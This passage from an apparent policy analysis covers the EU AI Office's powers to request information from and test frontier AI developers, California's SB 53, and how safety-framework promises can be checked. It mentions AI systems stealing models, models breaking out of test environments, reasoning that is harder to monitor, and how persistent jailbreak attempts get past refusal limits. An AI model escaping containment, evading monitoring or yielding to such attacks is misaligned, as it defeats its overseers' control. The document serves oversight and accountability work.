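Employees can also use the text to report violations. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its policy to give staff a way to report violations anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. G42 also promised anonymous reporting. Such reporting works better when the policy is precise, because employees can point to the clause the company has broken.

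In California, a published framework also has legal consequences under SB 53, which O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) dates to 29 September 2025. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, according to SaferAI, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance, according to Fortune. The Midas Project relied on SB 53 when it accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

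SaferAI says it remains unclear what counts as a violation of the law, and a company can more easily defend itself if its clause is ambiguous. The law's fines are also small for the largest developers. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

A company's written promises can also matter under other laws, because its statements can become evidence against it. The grounds CBS News reports for California's suit are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press, and CBS reports his allegation that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight.

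This gives companies a reason to promise less. If a precise commitment can lead to a fine or be cited in a lawsuit, lawyers will prefer "may" to "will". SaferAI accepts this legal exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. The Code partly counters the incentive, because a signatory cannot remove the Code's requirements by editing its own policy. A crosswalk helps by comparing each new version of a company's framework with the same list of requirements, so that deleted promises are visible.

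Some clauses are much easier to check than others. Anyone can check a promise to publish test results with every major release by looking at the next release, but there may be no public evidence about a promise to guard against insider threats until something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They also suggest that companies publish a progress report, for example six months after signing. An analyst can apply the idea of specifying evidence to a crosswalk by adding a column for the public evidence that would show whether the company had kept each promise.

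## What can the EU AI Office check that outside analysts cannot?

That column would stay empty for many promises because the evidence exists only inside the company, but the AI Office can ask for it. Signatories already give the Office their full Safety and Security Frameworks and Model Reports. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has also been able to request further documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate models itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. These powers come from the Act, not the Code, so they cover Meta, which did not sign the Code, as well as the signatories.

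### What each kind of access could settle

The unpublished Framework would provide the information missing from many of the empty cells. The Office can check whether OpenAI has defined a cyberattack tier above Critical, and whether Google DeepMind identifies its "appropriate governance function". But if the confidential text uses "may" where the public text does, the match with the Code is still partial.

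A Model Report could fill in the cells marked "depends on the model" in the earlier comparison with Measure 4.1. It should show which tier a particular Gemini model has reached and which test results Google relied on. The random samples of inputs and outputs let the Office check the company's scoring, but the Code requires only five per evaluation. If a company had misjudged one answer in ten, five samples would contain no mistake about 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). To find the mistakes in those cases, the Office would need to request the full set.

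The Office can request internal records, which are the best evidence of whether a company reliably keeps a promise. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, dated records could show which safeguards OpenAI had activated before the release, but not whose interpretation of the trigger was right. The Office can also check whether OpenAI reported the July break-in at Hugging Face within the Code's deadline. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission learned of some cases from the press. The Office cannot obtain a company's records of an incident that the company never noticed.

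The AI Office could test a model directly to check whether its safeguards work. If a model got Microsoft's Low rating only because it refused dangerous queries, the Office's evaluators could try to get past the refusals and see what the model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules for such evaluations, which have been in force since 10 August 2026 and cover how a provider must grant access and how the Commission selects independent experts. Testing the model would reveal little about who approved its release or whether the company's own test environment could contain it.

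The EU has only recently gained this kind of access. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission depended on companies to offer it. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet produced any. Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that by mid-September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to most of the most advanced models and was testing them. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was still building its own secure test environments.

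Article 93 mainly lets the Commission act on a problem rather than gather more evidence of it. An analyst can only publish findings about a gap, while the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Commission prefers to start with less formal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves the Commission's powers for cases where those dialogues are not sufficient.

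### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests in the week of 24 August 2026. Virkkunen confirmed that it had used its new powers "this week" in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, which fits Virkkunen's statement. Mondaq's date of 29 August is probably wrong, because the press had reported the requests three days earlier.

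A Commission spokesman said in Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Virkkunen's breakdown, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, is about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright and training data. Some sources, including Mondaq, put more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but Virkkunen's figures fit the Commission's total better. Ten is also within the range of 5 to 15 providers for which the chairs drafted the safety chapter.

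The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that she also said the Commission did not send requests to some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. The lack of a request therefore does not indicate that a company's practices are better or worse.

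Nemko Digital, relaying Euractiv's report, gives the most detailed list of the safety subjects. The Commission asked how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or other AI systems. It also asked what access companies give external evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

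The question about theft by AI systems suggests that the Office takes the strict view of Measure 6.1 and counts AI systems among the "other expected threat actors". Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had sent companies guidance on external evaluation with the requests. This guidance could help settle what counts as "adequate" access for evaluators.

The legal form of the requests is less clear. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems, companies do not have to answer a simple request but risk a fine if their answer is misleading. For general-purpose models, however, it describes requests under Article 91 as binding and says the Commission can fine a company for ignoring one. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* also reports that Virkkunen had said beforehand that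 requests would become mandatory in August. The companies therefore probably had to answer, despite the title.

A request is a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains. It is not a finding of breach. Constantin relays a Euronews report that the Commission was already "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, but in November Virkkunen still said investigations could follow.

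Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* that all the companies had replied by 9 November and the Office was analysing their answers. Three days earlier, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. As of early December, her remarks are the latest public account of the replies, and they don't indicate whether the answers were satisfactory.

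### What stays hard even with access

The Office's right to ask about pre-release tests is disputed. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers these tests. The Commission can argue otherwise, because providers must notify it when they learn that they are developing one of the most advanced models, which may be well before release. But a duty to notify does not necessarily include a duty to run tests safely, so the rules may not cover the July incidents.

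The Office also has limited staff. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is about four people for each of the ten companies asked about safety, even if they did nothing else. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

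Even a well-staffed Office would struggle to compare what companies submit. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. For example, as described earlier, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon compares its models with other publicly available tools.

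Two equally helpful models can look very different in their Model Reports if the companies use different baselines. Suppose 40% of novices can complete a laboratory planning task with either company's model. Without the models, 20% can do it using the tools of 2021 and 32% using today's. The company that uses the 2021 baseline would report that its model doubled the success rate, while the company that uses today's would report an increase of a quarter.

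GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks. If the format required success rates with and without the model, the Office could compare the two 40% figures in the example directly. A standard format would not be enough if one company tested biology students for a week and the other tested experts for an hour. Identical tests would fix that, but companies could prepare their models for a test they knew in advance, and a fixed test would soon stop being state-of-the-art. A small common test alongside each company's own tests is probably a better compromise.

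GovAI also recommends testing models offered through trusted access programmes, which give vetted users different terms from the general public. Evaluations have mostly covered the standard release, so a Model Report could describe the public version accurately but reveal little about the version vetted biologists can use. Another recommendation is to link each capability threshold to a named response, and analysts can already look for these links in public policies. Some of GovAI's nine recommendations depend on new guidance or a revised Code, so a crosswalk should not treat those as existing requirements.

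Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, proposes that the next version of the Code include a public taxonomy, maintained by the Office, of the points in a model's life cycle where a company has to make a value judgement. Companies would place each decision in the taxonomy and explain the principles behind it, but would still be free to decide as they wished.

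Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 20. OpenAI's rule gives a score of 80%, counting refusals as failures gives 50%, and leaving them out gives 71%. If every company had to state its rule in the same place, the Office would at least know when two scores were not comparable, and with the underlying counts it could recalculate them.

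The taxonomy would help less with another of her examples. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and relied mainly on its alignment (whether the model itself aims to behave as intended). No recalculation could put that decision and another company's on a common scale. The Office could see which companies were outliers, as Martino Lena intends, but an outlier might be the most careful company. OpenAI's rule on refusals, for instance, is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a model's abilities than to miss them.

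Companies could also fill in the taxonomy with stock phrases. Martino Lena deliberately leaves open what a good justification looks like, so a company could disclose every decision and still give poor reasons. The Office would have to ask for the evidence behind the important entries, and it would need a way to choose them.

### Turning a partial match into a request

A public crosswalk can help the Office choose what information to request, because a well-described partial match identifies the missing evidence. A row that reads only "partial, 50%" would be of little use for drafting a request. According to Mondaq, a request under Article 91 must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

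On the strict reading described earlier, xAI's limit of fewer than 1 in 20 answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries only partly matches Measure 5.1, because xAI does not promise that its model will stay under the limit while testers attack it. After checking that xAI's current policy still has the limit, an analyst could draft this request:

> For the named model and version, provide the results of all tests of the limit on restricted biology and chemistry queries completed before release. For each test, state the number of queries and the number answered, separately for ordinary prompts and for attempts to bypass the refusals. Describe the attack methods and state how many attempts testers had for each query. Include the complete inputs and outputs.

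The AI Office would base the request on Articles 91 and 55 of the Act, because the Code alone is not a sufficient legal basis. The purpose would be to assess whether xAI adequately mitigates the risk of biological and chemical misuse.

The request includes the number of queries because a small test can be misleading. A model that answers exactly 1 in 20 restricted queries, just missing the limit, would still answer none of 20 randomly chosen queries about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt to get a dangerous answer had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. A model close to the limit could therefore pass xAI's test and still give a persistent attacker a dangerous answer.

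xAI's answer could change the verdict in either direction. If testers had attacked the model hard and it still refused almost everything, xAI's practice would be better than its policy, and the Office could ask it to write the test into its Framework. If xAI had tested only ordinary prompts, the gap in the text would also be a gap in practice. If the records were missing or unclear, the Office could run the attacks itself under Article 92.

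The public table might not change, because the answer could stay confidential. Companies submit documents to the Office through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission says protects their confidentiality. An analyst should keep the partial match until xAI or the Office publishes something that resolves it.

Analysts can publish such a row for the Office to find, but others can contact the Office directly. According to Mondaq, businesses that build on a general-purpose model have a right to complain to the Office, and a well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry. A company that uses xAI's model could attach the row and the draft request to its complaint. The Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. An employee who knew that nobody had tried to break the refusals could use it to report this and cite the same row.
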